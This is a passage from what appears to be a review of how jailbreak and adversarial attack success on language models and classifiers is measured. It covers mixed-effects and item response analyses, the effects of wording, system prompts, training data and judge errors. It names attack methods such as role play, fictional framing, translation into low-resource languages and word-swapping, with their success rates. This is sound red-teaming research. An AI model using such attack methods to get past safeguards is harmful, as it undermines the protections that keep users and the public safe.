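However, the same figures also show some overlap between the reviews that withstand each attack. If the four attacks succeeded independently, only 0.193 × 0.361 × 0.218 × 0.194, or 0.3%, of the reviews would withstand all of them, but 3.9% did, about 13 times as many. A small group of reviews therefore seems hard to attack by any of these methods. The detector also kept some of its ability to find universally robust reviews under BAE, with an F1 score of 0.250 compared with 0.129 for the better confidence-based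 method, although it failed on tweets.

### Mixed-effects models

For chat models, *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) tested whether some prompts succeed against every model. It used 726 prompts by 26 red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developers can fix it. Half the prompts were text only, and half combined text with an image. All of them went to four models that accept both, and 17 raters scored the 2,904 replies for harm. Attacks succeeded 62% of the time against Pixtral 12B, 39% against Qwen VL Plus, 19% against GPT-4o and 11% against Claude Sonnet 3.5.

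They analysed the results with a mixed-effects model, a kind of regression that estimates the effects of several factors together. In simplified form, it is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{model}} + \beta_{\text{modality}} + \beta_{\text{model} \times \text{modality}} + \beta_{\text{strategy}} + u_{\text{prompt}} + v_{\text{participant}}$$

where p is the probability that an attack counts as successful and the left side is its log-odds. Modality means text alone or text with an image, and strategy is the type of jailbreak, such as role play. The full version also includes the kind of harm and the way the prompt used the image.

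The β terms are fixed effects, meaning a separate number for each setting the researchers want to compare, such as GPT-4o and Pixtral. For GPT-4o, text alone raised the log-odds of success by 2.39. For Qwen, the interaction term changed this by −3.39, so text alone lowered the log-odds by 1.00. The plain success rates show the same reversal, with GPT-4o at 30% for text and 8% for images, and Qwen at 32% for text and 45% for images.

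The terms u and v are random effects. The analysis treats the 726 prompts as a sample of the prompts that people might write and estimates how much prompts vary in strength. The participants are the raters, some of whom are stricter than others. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), averaging over more prompts reduces the error from random effects, but the influence of a fixed choice, such as the model, shrinks only when researchers average over several alternatives.

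Whether a factor is fixed or random depends on the research question. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) studies how the instructions given to red teamers affect their success, so it treats the instructions' properties as fixed and the target model as random.

### How much the prompts account for

Van Doren and Ford estimated a variance of 3.67 for prompts (a standard deviation of 1.92) and 0.43 for participants, both on the log-odds scale. Their model predicts that an average prompt succeeds against GPT-4o 6.7% of the time. The rate rises to 33% for a prompt one standard deviation stronger and falls to 1% for a prompt one standard deviation weaker.

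To turn the variances into shares, one more number is needed, for the chance variation that remains once the prompt, the participant and the fixed effects are known. In this kind of regression, it is the variance of the standard logistic distribution, π²/3 or about 3.29. Epidemiologists use the same constant. In *Analysis of factors associated with the first lumpy skin disease outbreaks in naïve cattle herds in different regions of Thailand*, for example, it serves to calculate how strongly outbreaks cluster by district. For prompts, the share is

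$$\frac{3.67}{3.67 + 0.43 + 3.29} = 0.497.$$

Prompts thus hold about half of the variance left after the fixed effects, and participants about 6%.

The prompts account for half of the remaining variance, which is less than half of the total. The four models' average log-odds are −3.54, −2.64, −0.80 and 0.92, which have a variance of about 3. Including this in the total lowers the prompts' share to about 35% and gives the models about 29%. This calculation is rough and leaves out modality and strategy, which are also properties of the prompts. The prompts' share would also have been larger if all four models had been as safe as Claude, because the models would have varied less.

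The estimate for prompts may also be too high, because each reply received about 16 ratings and the analysis has no term for the individual reply. If a prompt breaks one model, the analysis counts all the ratings of that reply towards the prompt's general strength, even if the prompt fails against the other three models.

The follow-up, *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), gives some support to this suspicion. It sent the same prompts to a newer model from each of the four developers and analysed all eight models together. The variance for prompts fell to 2.32 and the variance for participants to 0.36, so the prompts' share was 39%. The variance for prompts would be expected to fall if some prompts work only on particular models, because such differences average out as the number of models grows. But the estimates had not fully settled when the fitting program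 stopped, so the fall is weak evidence.

Neither study shows how large the effect of training data is. Both compare finished commercial models whose developers disclose little about their training, and Ford and colleagues say they can't attribute the differences to particular architectures or training methods. The share attributed to prompts could also include an effect of training data. If every developer trained its models on similar examples of refusals, none involving role play, role-play prompts would succeed against all the models, and their success would count as an effect of the prompts.

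Describing inputs more coarsely, by topic alone, explains less of the variation. *GuidedBench* (2025) used a similar analysis to divide the variation in jailbreak scores between the target model (22.7%), the harmful topic (14.3%) and everything else (63.0%). "Everything else" includes differences in strength between prompts on the same topic, which can be large. The topic's share also depends on how the replies are scored, and drops to 1.9% when the judge only checks for phrases that signal a refusal.

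### Item response models

Psychologists and exam boards have long had to separate the difficulty of questions from the ability of the people who answer them. Item response theory does this by estimating both from the same table of answers. In safety testing, the models take the place of the candidates, the prompts are the questions, and a safe reply counts as a correct answer. The usual version is

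$$P(x_{mj} = 1) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_m - b_j)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where x_mj is 1 if model m replies safely to prompt j. The model's ability θ_m measures its resistance, and b_j is the prompt's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance of a safe reply is 50%. The discrimination a_j measures how sharply the prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones. For a model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty, the chance of a safe reply is 62% if a_j is 0.5 and 95% if a_j is 3.

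If every prompt has the same discrimination, this becomes the Rasch model, in which a stronger prompt raises the log-odds of an attack by the same amount for every model. The random effect for prompts in Van Doren and Ford's analysis makes the same assumption. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested this assumption on eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts and up to 192 chat models. The data contradicted it on all eight, and within each benchmark the discriminations differed by a factor of about ten. The difference in strength between two prompts therefore depends on the model.

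A model's resistance also has more than one dimension. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate ability for each benchmark, one common factor explained only 47% of the variance, while three factors explained 77%. The researchers call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Models that scored well on two standard sets of harmful requests tended to score badly on a set of harmless requests that look harmful (correlations of −0.67 to −0.77), so some of their apparent resistance is a general tendency to refuse.

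Item response models can also show which prompts are worth using in an experiment. The information a prompt gives about a model is a²P(1 − P), where a is how sharply the prompt discriminates between models and P is the chance of a safe reply. A prompt that the model withstands half the time gives about 25 times as much information as an equally discriminating one that it withstands 99% of the time. An experimenter who compares two fine-tuning datasets using only prompts that the models almost always withstand could therefore miss a real difference.

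In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026), 67 of 77 models gave safe replies to a set of 1,000 red-teaming prompts more than 95% of the time, so their plain scores were nearly the same. Their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. This wide range suggests more precision than the data support, because the highest estimates rest on very few failures; a score of 99.9% means that the model failed on a single prompt.

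In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the replies of 50 chat models, then predicted the success rates of 2,622 prompts against 29 others. With only five prompts per new model, the average error was 12.5 percentage points. Comparing the new model's replies with those of known models as well reduced the error to 10.8 points.

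A prompt's estimated difficulty is relative to the models tested, a limitation it shares with Raina and Gales's universally attackable texts. Many prompts in these benchmarks are also direct requests, so their difficulty measures how hard they are to refuse rather than how well a jailbreak works.

### The same request in different words

An attacker can reword a request without changing its meaning. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reports how often eight chat models replied safely to one set of harmful requests, with and without jailbreak wording. With jailbreak wording, the rate of safe replies fell from 99.8% to 86.5% for Llama 2 7B Chat and from 94.8% to 35.4% for Qwen2.5 7B. The gap between the two models grew from 5 points to 51, so the effect of wording depends heavily on the model.

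It also depends on the type of wording. For another model, Pangu-Embedded-7B, the rate was 99.8% for plain requests and averaged 84.3% under attack. Turning the requests into poems lowered it only to 98.5%, so other types of wording must have caused most of the drop.

Wording matters even when nobody is trying to cause a failure. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered questions from standard tests of knowledge and reasoning by adding typos, extra spaces or quotation marks, or by paraphrasing them. For each model and test, they split the variance of the answers into two parts:

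$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y \mid D]\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\operatorname{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big]$$

Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D is the question and P is its wording. The first part of the variance measures how much questions differ in difficulty, and the second measures how much the answers to one question vary with its wording. If a model answers the same half of the questions correctly whatever their wording, all the variance is in the first part. If it answers every question correctly in half of its wordings, all the variance is in the second.

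Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most of the open models, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models from 2025. These shares are upper limits because Romanou and colleagues ran each test only once, so they may include chance variation in a model's answers. A single type of alteration changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. The study tested neither attacks nor safety, but an attacker who can choose the most damaging wording should do at least as well as one who picks at random.

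### System prompts

Developers usually put a system prompt before the user's message to tell a chat model how to behave. Helm and colleagues had a language model write 100 system prompts for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and tested the same jailbreak prompts with each one in place. The attacks' success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. The model's parameters never changed, so neither architecture nor training data can explain any of this variation.

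Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured a similar effect on the ability scale. They added a system prompt telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. On harmful requests, this raised the models' estimated ability by a median of 1.69 and a maximum of 3.94. If a model withstands a prompt of average discrimination (a = 1) half the time, a rise of 1.69 increases its chance of a safe reply from 50% to 84%.

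Studies that compare models need to give them the same system prompt, or at least report which one each model had. This is difficult with commercial services, where the provider may add instructions that the experimenter can't see. Even with the same system prompt, the comparison may be unfair, because one model may follow it more closely than another.

Defending against attacks may also make models answer fewer harmless requests. In another experiment, Helm and colleagues placed an example of an attack and a refusal before each prompt, choosing the example that worked best for each model. The share of harmless requests that the models answered, as measured by a judge that looks for refusal phrases, fell from 73% to 41%. The success rate of attacks not used to choose the examples fell by about as much.

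## Studies in which data and model both vary

Turbal and colleagues fine-tuned ten pretrained models on three datasets and attacked every resulting classifier in the same way. They didn't calculate how much each factor contributed, but their tables include the result for every combination, so readers can calculate it themselves.

### Transfer learning with ten models

The three datasets cover hate speech, political bias and gender bias, and each contains texts labelled as biased or unbiased. For direct fine-tuning, Turbal and colleagues trained a model on 600 examples from a target dataset. For transfer learning, they first trained it on 12,000 examples from one of the other two datasets and then on the 600. They attacked every classifier with TextFooler and with A2T, a faster word-swapping program that uses the model's gradients to find the words that matter most.

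The extra round of training raised the attack success rate in 88 of 120 comparisons, from an average of 46.2% to 49.4%. The table gives each model's average over both attacks and all three target datasets.

| Model | Parameters | Direct fine-tuning | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 46.6% | 53.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 41.5% | 49.0% |
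| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 40.6% | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 43.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-2-medium | 345 million | 40.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-2-large | 762 million | 44.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2-xl (LoRA) | 1.5 billion | 49.5% | 52.1% |
| Gemma 2B (LoRA) | 2 billion | 56.0% | 56.6% |
| Phi-2 (LoRA) | 2.7 billion | 50.0% | 48.8% |

Transfer learning reduced robustness less in the larger models. The attack success rate rose by 6 points for BERT but 2 for BERT-large, and by 8 points for RoBERTa but 4 for RoBERTa-large. With direct fine-tuning, size gave no consistent advantage, which fits the uneven results of Howe and colleagues. The three models with over a billion parameters were the easiest to attack after direct fine-tuning. But Turbal and colleagues trained these three with LoRA and updated all the parameters of the others, so the training method could be the cause instead of size.

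### Dividing the variation between dataset and model

The two attacks need separate calculations because their success rates put the datasets in opposite orders. After direct fine-tuning, TextFooler succeeded on average 68.7% of the time on gender bias, 58.9% on political bias and 50.5% on hate speech, while A2T averaged 27.2%, 35.2% and 36.6%. Both attacks targeted the same classifiers, so the reversal must come from the attacks and how they interact with each dataset.

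Under TextFooler, the model averages and the dataset averages each ranged over 18 points. Under A2T, the model averages ranged over 13 points and the dataset averages over 9. The next table divides the variance among the 30 direct fine-tuning results into shares for model, dataset and a remainder, which combines their interaction with chance.

| Results included | Dataset | Model | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
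| TextFooler, all ten models | 46% | 24% | 30% |
| A2T, all ten models | 31% | 33% | 36% |
| Average of both attacks, all ten models | 7% | 44% | 49% |
| TextFooler, without the LoRA models | 63% | 10% | 27% |
| A2T, without the LoRA models | 52% | 26% | 22% |

The dataset's and model's shares depend heavily on which results are included. Averaging the results of the two attacks nearly eliminates the dataset's share, because the opposite rankings cancel. Leaving out the three LoRA models makes the dataset's share at least twice the model's under either attack.

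Chance also inflates the model's share more than the dataset's, because each model's average is based on three results and each dataset's on ten. If all the remaining variation were due to chance, the corrected shares for all ten models would be 42% for the dataset and 9% for the model under TextFooler, and 27% for the dataset and 15% for the model under A2T.

By these figures, the dataset matters roughly as much as the model, or more, when the attacks are kept separate. But "dataset" here includes the test texts, as in the study by Dang and colleagues, so the calculation can't isolate how much of the dataset's share comes from training.

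### Changing only the first training dataset

The transfer-learning results allow a fairer comparison. For each target dataset, Turbal and colleagues trained two versions of every model, one starting with each of the other two datasets. Both versions then trained on the same 600 examples and were tested on the same texts. Apart from chance and small adjustments to the length of training, they differ only in the first 12,000 examples they trained on.

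Changing the first dataset moved the success rate up or down by 4.6 points on average. Two models with the same sequence of training differed by 6.1 points on average. So with the test texts held constant, the data had about three-quarters as large an effect as the model. Changing all the training data would probably have a larger effect than this, because the last 600 examples always came from the target dataset.

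Chance contributes to both figures. If repeated runs of the same training had a standard deviation of 4 points, two runs would differ by 4.5 points on average even if the first dataset had no effect. Turbal and colleagues report only one result per combination, so the actual chance variation is unknown.

Some of the data's effect seems real. Under both TextFooler and A2T, nine of the ten models fine-tuned on gender bias were easier to attack if they had first been trained on political bias rather than hate speech. The average difference was about 4 points. When the models were instead fine-tuned on political bias, the choice between gender bias and hate speech as the first dataset changed the average by less than 1 point.

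Turbal and colleagues also tried adversarial training, with attacked texts making up 10% of the training data, but the tables for this experiment contain errors. For BERT on hate speech, they list an accuracy of 78.3%, which falls to 30.4% under TextFooler. This implies an attack success rate of 61%, but the table lists 87%. The TextFooler results for GPT-2-large are identical with and without adversarial training. In the tables for the main experiment, the three measures agree with one another.

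### Released models and their descendants

*Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* tested models that other developers had released instead of training new ones. The researchers selected ten pairs of models from 45,688 text classifiers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In each pair, one model was a fine-tuned descendant of the other, and both had documented training data and at least 30 downloads in a month. The researchers attacked each model with six programs, using 100 texts from each of four collections of English reviews.

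Eight BERT-type pairs lost robustness, with the attack success rate rising by 16.84 points on average, while two ELECTRA pairs gained robustness. The abstract gives an average increase of 12.60 points. If that figure covers all ten pairs, the success rate fell by about 4 points on average in the ELECTRA pairs.

The split between the two groups is unlikely to be pure coincidence. If architecture had no effect and two of the ten pairs improved, the chance that those two would be the ELECTRA pairs is 1 in 45. However, this calculation wrongly assumes that the pairs are independent and differ only in architecture. Three of the eight BERT-type pairs start from the same financial classifier, so the eight have only six different starting models. The BERT group also includes versions of RoBERTa, which differ from BERT in pretraining.

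Some descendants also learned a different task from the original. In one BERT-type pair, the original detects hate speech in English tweets and the descendant detects harassment in Spanish. In another, the original classifies the sentiment of financial texts and the descendant sorts them by environmental, social and governance topics. These two pairs had the largest increases, of more than 30 and 35 points, and without them the BERT group's average would be below 12 points. In both ELECTRA pairs, the descendant kept roughly the same task. One pair detects suicidal language, and the other works with Malay and English and comes from a single developer.

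Two pairs aren't enough to separate the effect of ELECTRA's architecture from the effects of its pretraining, the new training data, the choice of task and the developer's methods. The researchers suggest that pretraining ELECTRA to detect replaced words helps it resist word-swapping attacks, an explanation that doesn't depend on its architecture.

The researchers also tested many of the models on texts that had little to do with the models' purpose. They ran both a Japanese sentiment classifier and a model for detecting suicidal language on English reviews. A model without labels for positive and negative reviews can't give a correct answer in the usual sense, and it is unclear what the researchers counted as a wrong answer.

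The models were already trained, so switching between the four review collections changed the inputs but not the training data. This had little effect on the average success rate, but the change in inputs was small, since three of the collections contain film reviews and the fourth product reviews. Texts that fooled the original model also fooled its descendant 78.57% of the time, compared with 58.24% for ordinary test texts. Some of the vulnerability therefore persisted through fine-tuning, either because the descendant inherited it or because those texts are easy to attack.

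A larger sample of descendants from one pretrained model would be more useful than ten mixed pairs. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 released descendants of four small chat models. Comparing the descendants of one of these models would keep the pretrained model fixed. But developers often don't fully document their training, and the descendants differ in fine-tuning method as well as data. Some developers edited the model's parameters directly or deliberately removed its refusals.

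### Data and model size in image recognition

The most direct comparison of data quantity with model size comes from image classification. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 classifiers with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They fitted each factor separately to get the reductions given earlier, which were 3.2 points for ten times as much data and 13.4 points for a model ten times as large.

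The larger models had generally trained on more images, with a correlation of 0.59 between the two factors. The figure for data therefore includes some of the benefit of size. Fitting both factors together gave

$$ASR = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\,\log_{10}(\text{parameters}),$$

with ASR in percent. The benefit of ten times as much data shrinks to about half a point, while the benefit of size hardly changes. Across the full range of the 36 models, the formula attributes a difference of about 2 points to data and 27 to size.

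Training data could still matter more than this suggests, because the formula only includes the number of images. For the largest DINOv2 model, which was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, the formula predicts a success rate of about 20%, but the actual rate was 10.3%. The selection of images or DINOv2's training method could explain the difference.

A comparison within one architecture also suggests a larger effect of data. Two models of the same design, trained on 400 million and 2.5 billion images chosen by the same method, had success rates of 27.1% and 24.3%. This is equivalent to a drop of 3.5 points for a tenfold increase in data, close to the original estimate of 3.2. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it avoids the link between data and model size.

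### Pretraining and fine-tuning methods for images

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) varied more factors at once, fine-tuning 40 pretrained image models on each of six small datasets with two kinds of adversarial training and three fine-tuning procedures. It tested the resulting 1,440 classifiers on unaltered images, images altered by three kinds of attack, and images with ordinary damage such as blur.

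The fine-tuning procedure made a large difference. The best combination, which used 50 passes through the data and updated all parameters, averaged 66% accuracy across all datasets and tests. The best results were about 41% with only five passes and 43% when the researchers trained only the final layer.

The procedure also changed which pretrained models did best. Models pretrained on attacked images took the top three places under both of the procedures that needed less compute, but the best of them ranked only ninth after 50 passes of full fine-tuning. How much the type of adversarial training mattered also depended on the architecture. One type, TRADES, penalises a model when its outputs differ between attacked and unaltered images. It worked better than standard adversarial training for convolutional networks, which process images with small local filters, but made little difference for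 attention-based models.

Convolutional networks had the best results on all six datasets. The 40 models also differed in pretraining, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The rankings combine results across datasets, so they don't show how much the choice of dataset contributed.

In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one pretrained image model with each of seven methods on each of five datasets. During training, they repeatedly measured accuracy with and without an attack, and kept the pairs of measurements that no other pair beat on both. Their score is the area under the curve through these points, so a high score means the method can achieve good combinations of accuracy and robustness.

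By the same calculation, the dataset accounts for 84% of the variance in their 35 scores and the method for 9%, with 7% left over. Again, the test images changed with the training images. The datasets also ranged from ten everyday categories to 200 species of birds, a much wider range than most developers would consider for one task.

BitFit, which updates only the constants that a network adds in each layer, scored highest on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules, scored highest on the other three datasets. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues conclude that BitFit suits simple tasks and Compacter complex ones, but Compacter led BitFit by only 0.01 on each of those three datasets.

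The length of training also mattered. On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories, accuracy under attack reached about 25% after 400 training steps for several methods, then fell to about 10% by the end of training, while ordinary accuracy rose to about 90%. Comparing two datasets after 400 steps could therefore give a different result than comparing them at the end, especially if one dataset takes longer to learn.

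### Differences between image and text models

These results may not apply to language models. In the study by Zimmerli and colleagues, "training data" mostly means the images used in pretraining, which are more like the web text used to pretrain a language model than a fine-tuning dataset. Their comparison of data with model size therefore doesn't test the claim about fine-tuning data, even for images.

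The attacks also differ. Zimmerli and colleagues covered images with geometric patterns, changed colours or backgrounds, and used drawings in place of photographs. They applied the same kinds of alteration to every model, whereas TextFooler searches for edits that fool a particular classifier. The other two image studies used attacks that also search for weaknesses, but they do so by making tiny changes to pixel values. Text attacks have to replace whole words or characters, and the allowed replacements depend on the sentence.

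The image models were also mostly much smaller than current language models. The largest in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* had about 90 million parameters, fewer than BERT-base. The paper states that language models need their own study because they involve different design and fine-tuning choices.

Images and text seem to respond differently to an extra round of training in one case so far. Zimmerli and colleagues compared two versions of an image model that both finished their training on the same 1.2 million images. The version that was first fine-tuned on a much larger collection had a lower attack success rate, 20.1% compared with 25.4%. For the text classifiers that Turbal and colleagues trained, an extra round on related data raised the rate by about 3 points on average.

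## When attack success rates can be compared

Turbal and colleagues attacked the same classifiers with two attack programs and got opposite rankings of their three datasets. A gap between two attack success rates can therefore come from the measurement, even when the models are carefully trained. Different numbers of attempts, a judge that misreads one model's replies, or an attack tuned on only one of the models can produce a gap that looks like an effect of training data or architecture.

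### Two conditions for a valid comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a clinical trial's survival rate estimates survival among patients outside the trial. To define this probability, researchers must specify what counts as a success, which requests an attacker might make, and what resources and information the attacker has. Comparing two ASRs requires conceptual coherence (the two probabilities are worth comparing) and measurement validity (each ASR measures its probability accurately). For example, comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one is incoherent, and enrolling more patients would not fix this.

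One study of Llama 2 13B Chat reported an attack success rate of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation collected 392 replies to each request, eight under each of 49 settings for generating text, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG used a single reply to each request. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%. The two rates measure different things, so they don't show which method is more effective.

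An ASR can also be invalid because the test prompts don't ask for anything harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 prompts that were meant to be harmful and found that one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, only one would clearly lead a compliant model to break OpenAI's policy. Fine-tuning that made a model more helpful would raise its ASR on such prompts without making it less safe.

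### Accuracy before the attack

Suppose classifier P labels 95% of texts correctly before an attack and 38% after it, while classifier Q labels 80% correctly before and 36% after. Their attack success rates are

(95 − 38)/95 = 60% and (80 − 36)/80 = 55%.

P has the higher accuracy under attack but Q has the lower ASR, so which model is more robust depends on the measure. The term "adversarial accuracy" adds to the confusion. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) defines it as 100 minus the ASR, which gives 40% for P and 45% for Q. If another paper used the term for accuracy under attack, P would score higher than Q.

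The attack success rate (ASR) still depends partly on ordinary accuracy, because a more accurate model is tested on more of the difficult texts. Suppose classifiers P and Q both classify the same 75 of 100 texts correctly, and the attack fools each of them on 40 of these. P also classifies 20 harder texts correctly, and the attack fools it on 17 of them. Q classifies five other texts correctly, and the attack fools it on four. P's overall ASR is then 60% (57 of 95) and Q's is 55% (44 of 80), even though they are equally robust on the 75 texts they share, with an ASR of 53%.

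*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends reporting accuracy before the attack, which takes no extra work and lets readers calculate both measures. Experimenters who have saved the result for each text can also calculate the rate on shared texts without running new experiments, but the shared set shrinks with every model added.

A chat model's attack success rate can include harmful requests that it would have complied with anyway. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna 7B complied with 24% of harmful requests without any jailbreak, according to a model judge, while Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B complied with none. Some of the successes against Vicuna may therefore have needed no attack. Counting only requests that a model first refused would correct this, but each model would then be tested on a different set of requests.

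### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If an attack has a 5% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has about a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Pandey and colleagues allowed five attempts on each of their 80 prompts, so their rates aren't comparable with those of a study that allowed one.

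Giving every model the same number of attempts makes the comparison fairer, but the result can still depend on that number. Suppose attacks on one model always succeed for the same 20% of requests and never for the rest, while attacks on another succeed 20% of the time for every request. With one attempt per request, both models have an ASR of 20%. If five attempts are allowed and one success is enough, the first model still has an ASR of 20%, but the second has 67%. Chouldechova and colleagues observed something similar in Llama 2 when they raised the temperature, a setting that makes replies more random. The average success rate of single replies stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 replies rose because more requests had a small chance of succeeding. Fine-tuning data could affect a model in the same way, and a test with one reply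 per request would not detect it.

Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna by changing the number of attempts. DeepInception, which uses a fictional story, had an ASR of 32% with one reply per request, while an attack that rewrites the request had an ASR of 64% with five separate searches. With five replies for DeepInception and one search for the rewriting attack, the ASRs were 66% and 16%. Five independent replies with a 32% chance each would have given DeepInception an ASR of 85%. The actual ASR was lower, as one would expect if some requests are much harder than others.

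They also sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each. In the main experiment, with one reply per request, none had succeeded. With 100 replies per request, the same model judge counted half the requests as successes. The researchers read the replies informally and put the figure at about 42%.

Evaluators can make attack success rates easier to compare by reporting them for several numbers of attempts and sending the unaltered requests equally often. The workload grows quickly, since 50 requests with 100 replies each mean generating and judging 5,000 replies per model. Attacks may still differ in effort when the numbers of replies are equal, because some also use computation to choose their prompts.

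### Errors by the judge

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three chat models and compared three judges of whether an attack succeeded. The first, a keyword check, counts a reply as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusals. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, prompted to check whether a reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

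The judges' counts differed most for attacks that translate requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Out of 150 cases, the keyword check counted 144 successes (96.0%), the classifier 94 (62.7%) and the model judge 4 (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which gives no help but contains no refusal. For DeepInception, however, the model judge was less strict than the classifier, counting 56 successes while the classifier counted none.

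Averaging their results over the eight attacks gives the following rates for each model:

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword check | 45% | 74% | 87% |
| Classifier | 15% | 18% | 28% |
| Model judge | 10% | 23% | 47% |

All three judges rank the models in the same order, but the gap between Llama 2 and Vicuna is 42 points with the keyword check and 13 with the classifier. Changing the judge alone could therefore change the conclusion of a study that compares a data effect with a model effect in points.

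Changing the judge can also change which model has the higher attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

They explain such reversals with a formula. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

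$$E(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% for one system, and 90% and 30% for the other. The judge's errors alone create a 14-point difference, even though its overall accuracy is the same for both.

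Fine-tuning can change how a model writes, so the same problem could affect comparisons between datasets. If training on short answers makes refusals terse, for example, a judge may recognise fewer of them.

An experimenter who knows both error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

This correction gives 50% for both systems in the example. To find the error rates, people have to label replies from every model. Estimating a rate near 80% with a standard error of 5 points takes 64 labels, so two models fine-tuned on two datasets need at least 512 labels, with 64 successes and 64 failures for each of the four combinations. The correction also magnifies chance error, here by a factor of about 1.7 (1/0.6). If the judge is barely better than guessing, the denominator is close to zero and the correction is useless.

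*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies from four chat models under five kinds of attack, and compared them with the verdicts of four widely used judges. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Their accuracy also depended on which model wrote the replies. For plain requests, one judge correctly classified 45% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

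In ordinary use, the judges are more accurate than "coin flip" suggests. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that are easy to recognise. But when an attack makes many attempts, the difficult replies determine its attack success rate (ASR). Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of failures as successes, 50 independent attempts per request would produce an ASR of 39.5% without a single real success. On a small Gemma model, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts had the highest reported ASR, but it had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the share of positive verdicts that were correct.

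Human labels are still needed when several judges are used, because the judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. An easier option is to test only requests whose replies are easy to judge. Keeping the best 41 of 100 requests raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%, but this leaves out harms that are harder to recognise.

### Repeated runs

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) of Qualcomm measured how much the attack success rate (ASR) changes when the judge evaluates the same attack repeatedly. They tested four attacks on five chat models and counted a success only if the judge returned a harmful verdict every time. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 percentage points but did not change how the attacks ranked.

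All of this drop came from randomness in the judge. At temperature 0, requiring one verdict or ten gave the same ASR. At temperature 1, the ten-verdict rate for one attack was 32% instead of 86%. Monteuuis and colleagues recommend more than five verdicts for an unbiased estimate, but a stricter rule isn't necessarily more accurate. A judge that correctly flags a harmful reply 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removes the variation, though not any consistent mistakes.

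Repeating the whole attack with different seeds changed the attack success rate by up to 20 percentage points in most cases and by 50 in one. Monteuuis and colleagues attribute part of this to the test set, which had only ten prompts, so each prompt changes the rate by 10 points. Each additional seed requires another full run. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the need for repeated runs on commercial models, because their answers can still vary. In a test with 20 harmless prompts at this temperature, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%.

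### An attack tuned on another model

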